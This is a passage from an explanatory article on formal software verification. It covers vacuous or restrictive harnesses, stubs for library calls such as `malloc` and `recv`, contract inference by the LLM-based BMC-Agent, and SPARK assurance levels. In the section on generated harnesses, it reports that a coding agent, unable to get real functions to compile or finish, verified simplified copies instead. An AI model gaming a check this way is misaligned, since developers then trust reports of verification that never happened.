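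### Assumptions that exclude every input

Suppose the developer keeps the limit of 4 and then decides to concentrate on long messages by assuming that the counts add up to more than 16. Four counts of at most 4 can't add up to more than 16, so no message satisfies both assumptions. The solver receives this query:

```
(the message satisfies the assumptions)
    and (the run follows the program)
    and (the run violates P)
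```

The first line is false for every message, so the query is unsatisfiable whatever P says, and the checker reports a vacuous success.

Kolyakov and colleagues found a harness in `x86_64`, a Rust library for low-level hardware access, with a check that admits no inputs. The harness computes the condition `addr != A || addr != B` for two different addresses A and B, which is always true because no address can equal both. The check for non-panicking behaviour assumes that this condition is false. Whoever wrote the harness probably meant "and" instead of "or".

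The study found 35 harnesses with mistakes in what they check or allow, in ten of the 24 projects, and 34 of the 35 still passed. In 11 harnesses, the mistake excluded relevant inputs or prevented runs from properly testing the assertions. In the other 24, the assertion was wrong. Three of these used `=` where they needed `==`, so they assigned a value instead of comparing it. A language model helped search for the mistakes, and a researcher reviewed what it flagged. The true number may be higher.

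### Testing the harness

The easiest test is to add an assertion that always fails when reached. The developer puts `assert(0)` after the call to `expand` and runs the check again. If the check still passes, no run the harness allows reaches that line. This test detects the contradictory assumptions above, but it doesn't flag the harness that only limits counts to 4, because the assertion fails if even one run returns from `expand`.

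A *cover statement* makes the solver search for a run that reaches a given line with a given condition true. If the condition is `count > 4` inside the outer loop, the solver finds no such run, and the developer learns that the harness excludes larger counts. If the condition is `o == 16` at the end of the function, the solver finds a run with four counts of 4, which is reassuring but doesn't reveal the exclusion. Cover statements therefore depend on the developer thinking of the right condition, and a developer who thought of large counts would probably not have excluded them.

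Line coverage can be measured without such foresight. It is the share of the code reached by at least one run that the harness allows. Amusuo and colleagues (2025) found a FreeRTOS harness for TCP packets that covered only 10.76% of its code, because a wrong assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value. A harness for DNS replies covered 5.75%. The maintainers could have noticed both gaps by checking coverage.

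High line coverage is weaker evidence, because the single message (1, x) covers every line of `expand`. The median check in Kolyakov and colleagues' data covers 98% of the lines it could reach. Low coverage isn't always caused by a flaw in the harness. Of the 124 checks that covered less than half their lines, 63 used fixed inputs or configurations and 8 were vacuous, but in 46 the tool counted functions that no run could reach.

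The number of verified properties is a worse guide than line coverage, because CBMC also counts properties in code that no run reaches. In the AutoSOUP experiments, harnesses from an ordinary coding agent covered 58 lines on average and had 465 verified properties, while AutoSOUP's harnesses covered 109 lines and had 370.

Mutation testing changes the code on purpose and reruns the check. If the altered program still passes, the harness may be missing inputs or the property may be too weak. The harness with counts of at most 4 catches some obvious changes because its longest messages fill the buffer exactly. If `o` starts at 1 instead of 0, the last write moves to index 16 and the check fails. If `j < count` becomes `j <= count`, four pairs write 20 bytes and the check fails again.

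The bug in `expand` is a missing bounds check, so the original function has no check for mutation to delete. Mutation works better on a repaired version. Deleting the new check restores the original function, and the harness still passes, which shows that it never tested the check. A harness can also pass a mutated program for other reasons. If `expand` writes `count` into the buffer instead of `value`, the output is wrong but the memory accesses are still safe, so covering more inputs wouldn't catch the change. A mutation may also have no effect on what the program does. Someone has to work out which explanation applies.

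### Eighty-nine known defects

Undoing the fix for an old bug is a more realistic kind of mutation. In their 2025 study, Amusuo and colleagues selected 89 publicly reported memory errors in four operating systems for embedded devices: FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. They put each error back into the current code, usually by removing or disabling a validation check, and tested whether CBMC would find it. One researcher chose the 73 affected functions and inserted the defects. The others wrote the harnesses, knowing only which functions to check.

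The writers began with a harness that allocated the inputs and called the function, with every loop bound set to 1. They first got the check to finish, for example by replacing a complicated called function with a simpler stub. Next they raised individual loop bounds until the runs covered every reachable line. CBMC then reported memory errors, many of them caused by unrealistic inputs. For each error, the writers looked for the smallest assumption that would remove it and examined the calling code to see whether the real program could violate that assumption. If it could, they reported a defect. A harness was finished when the check terminated, covered all reachable lines and left no memory error unexplained.

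| Result | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found with the original harness | 66 |
| Found after raising a loop or string-length bound | 5 |
| Found after including another source file | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

The original harnesses found 74% of the defects. Only five (6%) required larger bounds, which gives some support to the small-scope argument for memory errors of this kind. Four of those five involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. The harness already covered the copying code, so the writers had no reason to raise the bound. `expand` has the same weakness because one iteration of each loop covers every line, but the overflow requires seventeen.

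The "other reasons" included two unsafe uses of `sprintf` (a C text-formatting function that CBMC doesn't support) and one error that required a timer event.

A check that runs out of memory doesn't falsely report "verified", but only four of the ten memory failures happened before the researchers had put the defect back. In the other six, finding the defect required adding another source file, which exhausted the memory. The smaller check, without that file, had presumably finished without finding anything. If so, as many as 19 of the 89 defects would have remained in code whose harness met all the criteria for being finished.

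The harnesses also exposed 19 new defects, including 12 out-of-bounds reads and five out-of-bounds writes. None was in FreeRTOS, probably because its maintainers had already checked the same functions. The new defects are good evidence that the writers weren't just looking for errors they had been told to expect. But they knew that every function contained a defect, which may have made them more persistent than a developer who expects the code to be correct.

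The 74% figure applies to memory errors in embedded C that someone had already reported. Errors that nobody has noticed may be harder to expose. The procedure also relied on judgement, since the harness writers had no automatic way to check callers and gave priority to assumptions that seemed unlikely to hold. The median harness took 72 minutes to write, but the researchers timed only the last 21 harnesses, after practising on 52 others.

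### Amazon's unit proofs

In *CBMC*, an interview by Junges (2025), Michael Tautschnig explains that Amazon stores unit proofs next to the source code and runs them automatically when the code changes. If a change violates a property, the developer gets a counterexample. Tautschnig describes a unit proof as checking "all possible inputs and executions up to the loop bound", but it checks only the inputs that its harness admits.

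Repeated runs don't correct a faulty harness. One of the mistakes that Kolyakov and colleagues found is in s2n-tls, Amazon's library for encrypted connections. A harness there contains this assertion, which should compare a two-byte number with its expected value:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

In C, `==` binds more tightly than `|`, so the assertion compares only `lo` with `*dest`. If `hi` isn't zero, the whole expression is true whatever `*dest` contains. The check can therefore pass after every change to the code even when the result is wrong.

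A harness for one function doesn't show whether a new caller respects its assumptions, because it never runs that caller. Written contracts help, but the caller still needs its own harness. Cook and colleagues note that when a function's precondition is part of a Kani contract, a harness for the caller fails if the caller violates that precondition.

Writing these harnesses by hand takes time. According to an Amazon report cited in the 2025 study, a new engineer needed a month to verify 1,500 lines of code.

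### Generated harnesses

Cook and colleagues describe a project on the Rust standard library, which has 33,955 functions. Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses in sixteen months. The project then built Autoharness, a part of Kani that generates a harness from a function's argument types. The harness gives each argument an arbitrary value of its type and calls the function once. If the function has a contract, Autoharness also assumes the precondition and checks the postcondition.

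Autoharness produced 16,748 harnesses. The 11,970 that passed covered 35% of the library's functions, and the other 4,778 failed because of missing models, timeouts or unsupported features. Autoharness skipped the remaining 17,207 functions. More than half of those were generic, meaning that they work for many types, and it couldn't choose a type for them. Another 3,826 had arguments, such as pointers and references, for which it couldn't generate values. A Rust version of `expand` that took references to its buffers would probably be skipped for the same reason.

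Autoharness covers every value of a type, so it doesn't wrongly limit counts to 4 unless a contract does. A pass can still be hard to interpret. Rust marks a function "unsafe" when callers must follow rules that the compiler can't check, and 622 such functions passed without any contract. Cook and colleagues say that these functions may be harmless under any call, or that Kani may lack the checks that would reveal a problem. The whole campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, which had already been tested for years.

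Types alone aren't enough to generate a harness for a C function like `expand`, because its signature doesn't specify that `in` points to `n` bytes. A generator has to get that relationship from another source, such as existing tests. *HarnessLLM* (2026) mentions PropProof, which converts tests written with a Rust testing library into Kani harnesses. Those harnesses probably keep whatever input ranges the test's author chose.

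Language models can work out such relationships by reading the surrounding code, but they also make unjustified assumptions. In the AutoSOUP study, Amusuo and colleagues put 60 known vulnerabilities back into Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG. AutoSOUP's harnesses exposed 40 of them, compared with 25 for Seeker, an existing memory-safety verifier, and 17 for a coding agent given only the goal and the criteria for a good harness.

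The agent often failed to get the real function to compile or finish, and then verified a simplified copy of it. Only 32% of its harnesses were valid, against 93% for AutoSOUP. The agent missed 14 vulnerabilities because of inaccurate assumptions about inputs or called code. The people in the 2025 study missed 23 defects with their original harnesses, but attributed only one miss to a limit on the input, where the harness allowed strings up to a length of 20 and the defect needed 32. The difference suggests that starting with permissive inputs and justifying each restriction is safer than asking a model for a harness that passes. The AutoSOUP experiments used GPT-5.3-Codex, and newer models may need less guidance.

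Shanmuganathan and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-6 Luna, on three old assertion failures in the network tool curl and the system library libuv. CBMC found all three using harnesses built by their agent, and a separate check of the counterexamples prevented 11 false alarms. On the corrected versions, CBMC proved the libuv function safe but returned "unknown" for both curl functions, so these results don't support labeling the repaired curl code "verified".

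## Assumed behaviour of code and systems outside the check

A harness can leave out real executions even if it admits every possible message. The code being checked depends on library functions, the operating system and hardware, and the checker often lacks their source code or can't handle a formula that includes it. Stubs and built-in models replace these components, and the verification claim holds only for executions that the replacements allow.

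### Permissive and restrictive models

The most permissive stub returns any value of the function's return type and puts arbitrary values into all the memory that the function could change. It can't make the check miss a bug, but it allows behaviour that the real function never produces. Kani's model of the sine function, which is of this kind, largely ignores its argument and returns any value between −1 and 1, so a correct program that relies on the sine of 0 being 0 fails its check. Developers can substitute a closer approximation, but Kani's documentation warns that an "overly precise" one may be unsound, because real results differ between platforms and compilers.

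A restrictive stub hides bugs. If a stub for reading a file always fills the whole buffer, the check misses errors that occur when the file ends early. A stub for the system clock that only moves forward misses errors that occur when someone sets the clock back. If the checker treats a hardware register as an ordinary variable, two consecutive reads give the same value, although a real device may change it in between. The checker cannot compare a stub with what it replaces, so it gives no warning in any of these cases.

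Tools also include models that users may not know about. Most are harmless. For example, Kani's versions of Rust's print macros skip the output. The models of memory allocation and threads matter more.

### Whether `malloc` can fail

C's `malloc` returns a null pointer when it can't supply the requested memory. The CProver manual's *memory-primitives* has an example program that stores 42 through the pointer if it isn't null and otherwise sets an error flag. In a model where `malloc` always succeeds, no run reaches the error-handling branch, so the check can't find mistakes there. The CBMC training page *How does malloc work?* calls such a model a problem for memory-safety checks because they should find null pointer errors.

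Both pages describe CBMC's default from before version 6.0, so the same harness and code can pass in an older version and fail in a newer one. Defaults also differ between tools. In Eva, an abstract interpretation tool in the Frama-C suite for C, `malloc` can fail by default, according to an answer Kiskowski forwarded to the Frama-C mailing list in 2018.

A developer can restore by hand the old assumption that `malloc` never returns null. Some proofs for FreeRTOS network code relied on this assumption, and a change credited to Tuttle and Kanhere added it to them as `__CPROVER_assume(pointer != NULL)`. The revised proofs still don't cover failed allocations, but readers can now see the assumption in them.

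A model can also be accurate for one function but not for similar ones. In *Model failures for calloc() and zalloc()*, an entry in a verification project's issue tracker, Novikov reports that the project's models allowed only `malloc` to fail, although much of the code used `calloc` and `zalloc`. He then extended the models so that these could fail too.

CBMC's model of memory allocation is inexact even when it allows allocation to fail. It never reuses the address of freed memory, so if a program allocates a byte, frees it and allocates another, CBMC proves that the two addresses differ. A real allocator may return the same address twice. The check would therefore miss a bug in a program that compares an old pointer with a new one to tell whether an object has been replaced.

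### Threads treated as sequential code

Kani doesn't support concurrency. It issues a warning for concurrent code and compiles it as if it were sequential. According to its documentation, users shouldn't trust results for code with atomic operations, which threads use to share data safely, because Kani assumes that nothing else runs at the same time.

A sequential check can miss an overflow in the version of `expand` that keeps its write position in a global variable `pos`. Suppose the function now correctly compares the length of each part with `cap - pos`, and `pos` is 10 in a 16-byte buffer. Two threads each decode a part that expands to five bytes. If they run one after the other, the first moves `pos` to 15, and the second rejects its part because only one byte is free. If they run together, both can pass the length check while six bytes are free, before either writes, and their ten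 bytes then run past the end of the buffer. The sequential check passes because it covers only runs in which one call finishes before the next begins.

CBMC can analyse concurrent programs, but by default it assumes *sequential consistency*, meaning that all threads see all writes in one common order that matches the order within each thread. Many processors don't guarantee this. On an ARM processor, for example, if one thread writes some data and then sets a "ready" flag, another thread can see the flag before the data unless the program uses special instructions to prevent it. CBMC's default check doesn't cover that run. Debian's copy of the CBMC manual page lists an `--mm` option for selecting a different memory model.

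### `expand` with a `recv` that never fails

Suppose a developer repairs `expand` by testing the output position before each write:

```c
if (o < cap)
    out[o++] = value;
```

The developer then checks the function together with its caller, which needs a stub for `recv`:

```c
ssize_t recv(int fd, void *buf, size_t len, int flags)
{
    ssize_t r;
    __CPROVER_assume(r >= 0 && r <= 8);
    return r;
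}
```

The stub returns any length from 0 to 8. It doesn't write to `buf`, but that makes no difference because `msg` has no initial value, so CBMC treats its contents as arbitrary. With at most 8 bytes, the outer loop runs no more than four times, so bounds of 5 and 256 are enough. The unwinding assertions pass, and CBMC reports success.

The real `recv` returns −1 when it fails, for example because the other side has reset the connection. The caller casts this to `size_t`, which has no negative numbers, so `n` becomes 2^64 − 1. The condition `i + 1 < n` then allows about nine quintillion iterations. The fifth reads `in[8]` and `in[9]`, past the end of the 8-byte message. The new test protects only the output buffer, so `expand` keeps reading until it reaches memory the program is not allowed to access, and the program crashes. Someone at the other end of the connection could probably cause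 this crash on purpose.

Changing `r >= 0` to `r >= -1` in the stub exposes the bug. The unwinding assertion fails with an outer bound of 5, and raising the bound to 6 includes the fifth iteration in the formula, so CBMC reports the read of `in[8]`. Testing for a negative result in the caller before the cast fixes the bug.

A developer can easily end up with the restrictive stub. The most permissive stub lets `recv` return 100 for an 8-byte buffer, which causes a false alarm. Limiting the result to the possible message lengths, 0 to 8, removes the false alarm, but it also removes the real failure from the check.

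Bugs in the handling of failed operations are common even in mature software. Sun and colleagues submitted 42 fixes to the Linux kernel after checking its drivers, and the maintainers have merged 14. At least ten of these concern what a driver does after an operation has failed, such as ignoring a clock's failure to start or switching off a clock after the device failed to suspend. If every stub reported success, no run would reach the code that executes after a failure.

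### Contracts as stubs

Using a contract as a stub avoids some of the guesswork. In *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a contract has a precondition, a postcondition and a *write set*, which lists the memory that the function may change. Kani first checks the function against its contract, then replaces the function with the contract when it checks callers. At each call, it asserts the precondition and lets the result be any value that satisfies the postcondition.

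The example is `gcd`, a function from Firecracker, the software that runs virtual machines for Amazon's Lambda service. It computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers in up to 93 loop iterations. A bounded check of all inputs didn't finish within an hour. With a loop invariant, Kani proved the function's contract in 0.54 seconds. The contract guarantees only that the result is positive, because the solver couldn't prove automatically that the result divides both inputs.

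When Kani checks the caller, it replaces `gcd` with a stub that can return any positive number. For the inputs 4 and 6, the stub can return 5, although the real answer is 2. The caller's check finishes in seconds and covers every value that `gcd` can really return. If the caller were correct only when given a true divisor, the check would raise a false alarm. A proved contract can therefore be too weak to be useful, but it can't cause the check to miss a bug in the caller, as the `recv` stub does.

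Nobody proves a contract for `recv` this way, because its behaviour depends on the operating system and the network. Its contract has to come from documentation, and a developer who overlooks the −1 error return there will also leave it out of the contract.

### When function results add up to a program result

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines separate results for individual functions into a result for the whole program. Write Pre(f) and Post(f) for a function's precondition and postcondition, and P for the safety property. The rule is:

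```
for every function f, assuming Pre(f) on entry
and Post(g) after each call to another function g:
    P holds throughout f
    Pre(g) holds at each call to g
    Post(f) holds when f returns

and Pre(main) holds when the program starts

then P holds throughout the program
```

This reasoning is not circular, even when two functions call each other and the check of each assumes the other's postcondition. If any of these statements failed during a run, one would have to fail first. Everything the running function relied on would have been true until then, and its own check rules out a failure under those conditions, so none of the statements can fail.

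Sun and colleagues list the conditions for a result obtained with stubs to hold for the real functions. Applied to `expand` and its caller, they are:

- `expand` must have passed its own check, including the safety property and the postcondition. If that check timed out, the caller's result depends on an unproved contract.
- The caller must establish the precondition at every call, which here means that `in` points to `n` readable bytes.
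- The stub must allow every effect of the real function. If `expand` also changes `pos` and the stub doesn't, the caller's check uses an outdated value.
- The check of `expand` must cover the calls that actually occur. A result for messages of up to 8 bytes says nothing about a caller that passes 64.
- The formula must represent the program correctly within the bound, including the size of types such as `size_t`.

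If other programs can call a function, the verification result also depends on those programs meeting the function's preconditions, because their code is outside the check. Suppose a library exports the repaired `expand`, every call inside the library passes the true message length as `n`, and all the checks pass. Another program then calls `expand` with `n` taken from a length field in the message. If the message has 8 bytes and the field contains 200, `expand` reads up to 192 bytes past the end.

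The result for each function still holds, since it applies only to calls that satisfy the precondition. But it no longer follows that the library never reads outside its buffers. The library can't detect a false length, because standard C provides no way to determine how many bytes can safely be read through a pointer. The results therefore establish at most that the library stays within its buffers as long as outside callers pass true lengths.

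Sun and colleagues distinguish active defects, which some existing caller can trigger, from latent ones, which none can. The original `expand` has an active defect because its caller passes on unchecked network data. If its only caller built all messages itself and kept the counts small, the same missing check would be a latent defect. Reporting every latent defect overwhelms developers with failures that can't happen today, but ignoring them all misses failures that outsiders can trigger through a public function. Latent defects probably matter more in model-written code, because a later change can add a caller without anyone noticing the unwritten rule that existing callers follow.

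### How BMC-Agent infers and revises contracts

Sun and colleagues built *BMC-Agent* to apply assume-guarantee reasoning to code without contracts. Language models propose contracts and settings, and a bounded model checker, usually CBMC for C and Kani for Rust, tests them.

A model drafts a contract for every function, starting with functions that others call. It reads the function's body and a limited number of its call sites, and gives priority to what the callers do because a contract based on the body alone could present a bug as intended behaviour. Another model chooses the properties to check, the unwinding bounds, the time limit, and which called functions to include in full and which to replace with their contracts. A conventional program then builds the harness, so the language model doesn't write it freely.

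The paper's main example is `read_u32`, a function adapted from a model-written operating system. It combines four bytes into a number without checking that four bytes are available. The model first proposes the precondition that the pointer `p` isn't null. CBMC finds a counterexample in which `p` points to fewer than four bytes, so the read of `p[3]` is out of bounds.

BMC-Agent doesn't report a counterexample immediately. It applies four tests:

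1. *Callee feasibility.* BMC-Agent replaces the stubs with the real functions, keeps the inputs from the counterexample and runs the checker again. If the failure disappears, a stub had allowed something impossible.
2. *Input reachability.* The checker works up through the callers and determines at each step whether the caller can supply the required values. It checks each step separately, so a chain of possible steps may still not fit together in one run.
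3. *Dynamic replay.* A language model writes a program that starts from the highest caller found and tries to trigger the failure. BMC-Agent compiles and runs it, and counts a crash only if it happens during or after the call to the function under check.
4. *Realism audit.* Fixed rules remove known kinds of false alarm. A language model then judges whether the real system could get into the required state. It may reject a counterexample that needs an impossible hardware state, for example.

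In the `read_u32` example, every existing caller checks the length first, so none can cause the failure. A model therefore proposes a stronger precondition that requires four readable bytes. CBMC proves the function safe under that precondition, and later checks must show that the callers satisfy it.

Strengthening a precondition always makes counterexamples disappear, whether or not they were real. To prevent abuse, Sun and colleagues define a new clause as *admissible* if it meets four conditions:

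| Condition | Meaning | Enforced by BMC-Agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | It excludes the rejected counterexample | Yes, by construction |
| Satisfiable | It still allows some execution | A test with `assert(0)` can check this |
| Justified | No observed caller violates it | A solver checks the observed calls |
| Non-deleting | Any other counterexample it excludes has also been judged false | No |

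BMC-Agent doesn't enforce the last condition because the solver would have to list every possible counterexample, and the solver reports only some. Suppose `expand` has one observed caller, which never uses a count above 4, and CBMC reports an overflow with a count of 200. BMC-Agent may reject this counterexample as unreachable and add the precondition that all counts are at most 4. This precondition also excludes the message (17, x), which no test has examined. `expand` then passes even though it lacks a bounds check.

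Sun and colleagues prove that a justified clause never removes a counterexample that an observed caller and the real called functions can produce. This prevents the loss of active defects, as long as the solver check behind "justified" is correct and covers enough executions. Latent defects can still be lost, because an outside program can send `expand` a count of 17 if the function is public.

The contracts also depend on how BMC-Agent translates them. According to the README for AProver, the project's public version, clauses in ordinary language become comments if they match no known pattern. Conditions about locks are also left out of the harness. Dropping a precondition only makes the check stricter, but dropping a postcondition leaves it untested. A reader who sees the full contract next to a successful result could think the checker had confirmed all of it.

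### Results on VibeOS

VibeOS is an operating system for ARM processors, written in about 15,000 lines of C with substantial help from a language model. Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 of its functions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

CBMC produced 3,670 counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups by function and type of error. The first three tests left 161 for the realism audit, and 43 candidates reached the final report. After reading the source code, the researchers confirmed 21 of them (49%) as bugs that can occur in VibeOS. Over 611 rounds of revision, the solver checks rejected 95 of the stronger contracts that the models proposed.

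The researchers estimate the cost at $89.71, or 15 cents per function. They had usage records for only 43% of the calls to language models and assumed that the other calls cost the same on average. The estimated total comes to a little over $4 per confirmed bug, not counting the time people spent reviewing the 43 candidates.

FM-Agent, run for comparison, also infers contracts but relies on a language model's reasoning to check them. It reported 120 candidates, of which 20 (17%) were real.

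| Type of confirmed bug | FM-Agent | BMC-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow, truncation or invalid shift | 11 | 13 |
| Out-of-bounds access or invalid pointer | 2 | 7 |
| Broken function contract or wrong order of steps | 6 | 0 |
| Unchecked length in a network packet | 1 | 1 |

BMC-Agent found more memory errors but none of the bugs in which a function doesn't behave as documented. For example, a VibeOS function for playing sound reports success even if it fails partway through. Checks for runtime errors can't detect this, and a postcondition inferred by the model helps only if it describes the intended behaviour rather than the actual behaviour.

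Together, the two systems found bugs in 29 functions, but both found bugs in only four of them. FM-Agent found arithmetic or memory errors in ten functions for which BMC-Agent has no confirmed bug. BMC-Agent may have missed some of these because a relevant check was switched off or a precondition excluded the failure. In others, validation may have discarded a real counterexample. Nobody knows how many bugs VibeOS contains, so these results show how often a report is right but not how many bugs remain.

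Sun and colleagues also removed parts of BMC-Agent and reran it on 47 functions that contained 11 of the confirmed bugs. The number found fell to 7 without dynamic replay, to 2 with fixed settings instead of per-function settings, and to 1 without the realism audit. Removing the audit loses real bugs because, besides filtering, it identifies which contracts need revision, and the later checks are less useful without those revisions. The numbers are small, and the comparison counts only bugs that the full system had already found, so it can't show whether a simpler version would find different ones.

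In eleven other projects, BMC-Agent led the researchers to 68 more defects. Of these, 51 were in projects that an automated service continuously tests with random inputs. The largest group, 32 defects, was in the bootloader U-Boot, which had only recently joined that service. Several occur only when someone attaches a storage device with malicious contents, an input that the service had no test for.

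The researchers also tested the inferred contracts separately, using the deductive verifier Frama-C/WP. BMC-Agent produced contracts and loop annotations sufficient to prove 209 of 251 small C programs, while AutoSpec, a system made for this purpose, did so for 219. The benchmark supplies the properties to prove, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out what a program is supposed to do.

### What BMC-Agent records as "verified clean"

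BMC-Agent labels a function *verified clean* if the checker finds no violation of the selected properties within the bound, under the inferred precondition and with the chosen stubs. The checker assumes each stub's postcondition is true. Because BMC-Agent checks functions in parallel, a caller can get this label even if a function replaced by one of its stubs later fails its own check or times out. In that case, the label doesn't carry over to the real program.

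The experiments used CBMC 5.95.1. Unless BMC-Agent sets these options itself, that version assumes that `malloc` never fails and doesn't add unwinding assertions. The README gives a default bound of 4, although a model can choose a different one for each function.

Many functions in well-tested libraries received the label, including decoders in the encryption library OpenSSL. Sun and colleagues call this "verification evidence" for the checked properties within the bound, and write that the system doesn't aim for "unbounded proofs of program correctness". The project's website uses less careful wording about AI-written systems: "AProver proves it correct".

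According to the README, BMC-Agent verified 22 of 30 functions in llm.c, a program that trains the language model GPT-2, with every dimension of the data limited to 4. The smallest GPT-2 model uses vectors of 768 numbers. The harness also assumed that each pointer stored in the program's data structures was either null or backed by allocated memory. These restrictions made the checks feasible, but the result does not cover an overflow that occurs only at full size or a pointer to memory the program has already freed.

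## What proving the absence of runtime errors leaves open

VibeOS's sound function reports success after a failure. BMC-Agent confirmed no bugs of this kind. Larger bounds, more inputs or better stubs wouldn't help find them, because checks for runtime errors don't cover what a function reports. Automatic checks are often limited to runtime errors because checking for these doesn't require anyone to write a specification.

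### Runtime errors in C and Rust

The C standard leaves the effect of some operations undefined, including accessing memory outside an array or after freeing it, following a null pointer, overflowing a signed integer, dividing by zero, and shifting a 32-bit number by 32 places or more. Compilers may assume that these operations never happen, so a program that performs one can crash, continue with wrong data or appear to work. C analysers look mainly for such errors.

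By default, CBMC doesn't report unsigned overflow, because C defines the result as wrapping around to zero and continuing from there. The user can turn on an extra check to report it. Another optional check covers conversions that lose part of a number. Without it, CBMC reports nothing when a program stores a length of 65,540 in a 16-bit unsigned variable, which changes the value to 4. CBMC also doesn't report reads of uninitialized variables by default.

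Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could use freed memory or let two threads change the same data without coordination. An index outside an array causes a panic before the access happens. For most Rust code, an analyser such as Kani therefore has to prove that the program never panics. In code marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less, the analyser also has to look for the same memory errors as in C. Integer overflow panics in Rust's debug builds but by default wraps in release builds, so a program can crash in testing and compute a wrong number in production. Converting an integer to a smaller integer type with `as` drops the high bits without a panic in either build.

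A program can avoid all these errors and still be wrong or dangerous. If `expand` mixed up the two bytes of each pair and used the value as the count, nearly every output would be wrong, but a bounds check would still keep the writes inside the buffer. A server that sends any requested file without checking whether the user may read it can also be free of runtime errors.

Data can also leak without an out-of-bounds read. Suppose a program reuses `buf` and forwards all 16 bytes after `expand` has written only 5. The other 11 bytes are left over from the previous message, which may belong to someone else. They are inside the buffer and already initialized, so no runtime-error check fails.

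A proof that a program has no runtime errors also leaves open whether it terminates. In `expand`, `j` and `count` are 8-bit numbers, so `j` returns to 0 after 255. If the loop condition were `j <= count`, it would always be true when `count` is 255. With a bounds check before each write, the message (255, x) would then hang the program without causing a runtime error. A bounded checker with unwinding assertions would catch this, since no bound is high enough for the loop, but an abstract interpreter that looks only for runtime errors would not.

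### How intervals cover every run

An abstract interpreter can clear the repaired write in `expand` without an unwinding bound. With a capacity of 16, the write is:

```c
if (o < 16)
    out[o++] = value;
```

The index `o` starts at 0. One iteration can raise it to 1, so the analyser merges the two possibilities into the interval from 0 to 1. The next iteration extends this to 2. To avoid counting upwards for a long time, the analyser then *widens* the interval, which means that it guesses a much larger one, here every number from 0 up. It tests the guess by working through one more iteration:

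```
top of the loop:       o is 0 or more
inside the if:         o is 0 to 15      (the write is in bounds)
after the write:       o is 1 to 16
if the test fails:     o is 16 or more
back at the top:       o is 0 or more    (no change, so stop)
```

The interval contains the starting value, and an iteration that begins inside it also ends inside it. By induction, `o` stays in the interval however often the loop runs, and the write always goes to an index from 0 to 15. The analyser has found a crude loop invariant by itself.

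The interval also contains numbers such as 1,000, which `o` never reaches. This causes no false alarm at the write, but it would cause one if the program later read `out[o - 1]` after checking that `o` isn't zero. Many analysers reduce this problem by first trying numbers from the program as bounds when they widen an interval. Here the test contains 16, and the interval from 0 to 16 still holds after another iteration, so the analyser wouldn't raise the false alarm.

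The intervals cover every real execution, so if such an analyser reports no errors, then under its assumptions the errors it checks for cannot occur. Eva, the Frama-C tool that by default treats `malloc` as able to fail, works this way.

Many widely used analysers are heuristic instead, giving up the guarantee to save time and produce fewer false alarms. Clang's static analyser, for example, follows individual paths through a function and by default goes round each loop only a few times. The overflow in the original `expand` needs seventeen iterations, so an analyser with such a limit can miss it. Other tools suppress a warning if they can't find a caller that passes bad data. A developer can write down what a bounded check covered, even if that was very little, but usually can't do the same for a heuristic analyser. A run without warnings from such an analyser therefore proves nothing, although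 any warnings it does produce may be worth reading.

### The repaired `expand`

The repaired function tests `o < cap` before each write. If `n` is the true length of the message, the function reads only inside `in` and writes only inside `out`, so any kind of sound analysis can pass it. The same argument works for capacities other than 16 and for messages of any length that fits in memory.

Given the message (17, x), the function writes sixteen bytes and returns 16. It does the same for (16, x) and (255, x), so the caller can't tell a complete output from a shortened one. In a program with a longer message buffer, the output could be a file name. The name `/var/app/tmp/old2` has 17 characters, and without the last one it refers to a different directory, which the program might then delete.

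A much simpler function passes the same check:

```c
size_t expand(const uint8_t *in, size_t n,
              uint8_t *out, size_t cap)
{
    return 0;
}
```

The function makes no memory accesses, so it has no runtime errors for any input, including a false message length. The property does exclude some programs, including the original `expand`, so the result isn't vacuous. But the property doesn't require the function to decode anything.

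The property also doesn't specify what should happen to a message with an odd number of bytes, so someone has to decide. `expand` ignores the last byte, which may be what the format's designer wanted or may hide a damaged message.

### SPARK's five levels

SPARK is a version of the Ada programming language made for proof, and its developers have named the steps between these properties. *Applying SPARK in Practice*, a guide from AdaCore, which makes the SPARK tools, lists five levels. The last column of the table applies them to `expand`.

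| Level | Requirement | For `expand` |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | valid SPARK code | uses only language features that the tools can analyse |
| Bronze | initialised variables and correct data flow | never reads a variable before setting it |
| Silver | absence of runtime errors | stays inside `in` and `out` |
| Gold | key integrity properties | never returns a shortened output as if it were complete |
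| Platinum | full functional proof of requirements | produces the right bytes and length for every message |

The original function fails at Silver. The version that stops when `out` is full and the version that only returns 0 both reach Silver but fail at Gold. Another version rejects oversized messages with an error code but writes `count` where it should write `value`. It reaches Gold but fails at Platinum.

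The Gold level depends on which properties a team chooses. AdaCore's examples are proving that critical data stay consistent throughout a run and that a system changes state only in permitted ways. If the only Gold property for `expand` were that the returned length never exceeds `cap`, the function that returns 0 would pass again.

At the Silver level, the tool GNATprove shows that the program never raises an unexpected exception or fails an assertion. Programs often contain defensive code that raises an exception when an input is out of range, and GNATprove must prove that this exception can't occur either. AdaCore therefore tells users to turn the range into a precondition, which GNATprove checks at every call. For `expand`, the precondition could be that the counts add up to at most `cap`. GNATprove would then report the caller, because it passes on network data without adding up the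 counts. A repair inside `expand` would hide this missing check.

According to the slides *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK* (2017), each level builds on the ones below it and takes more effort. The higher levels need more contracts and loop invariants, as well as *ghost code*, which exists only for the proof and has no effect on the running program.

The levels rank properties but don't specify how many executions a check covers. GNATprove's Silver result holds for loops of any length, while CBMC's default checks target roughly the same property but may cover only short runs. Two results labeled "no runtime errors" may therefore differ in strength.

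### Machine-checked proofs that programs don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an October 2026 project that used an exceptionally strong method to prove a property close to Silver. Working with the verification firm Theorem, the company used its Claude models to prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

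The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source software. Each open-source project supplies small test programs, called entry points, which pass the generated bytes to the library. An entry point for `expand` would look much like the harness from the first section, except that a fuzzer would choose the message.

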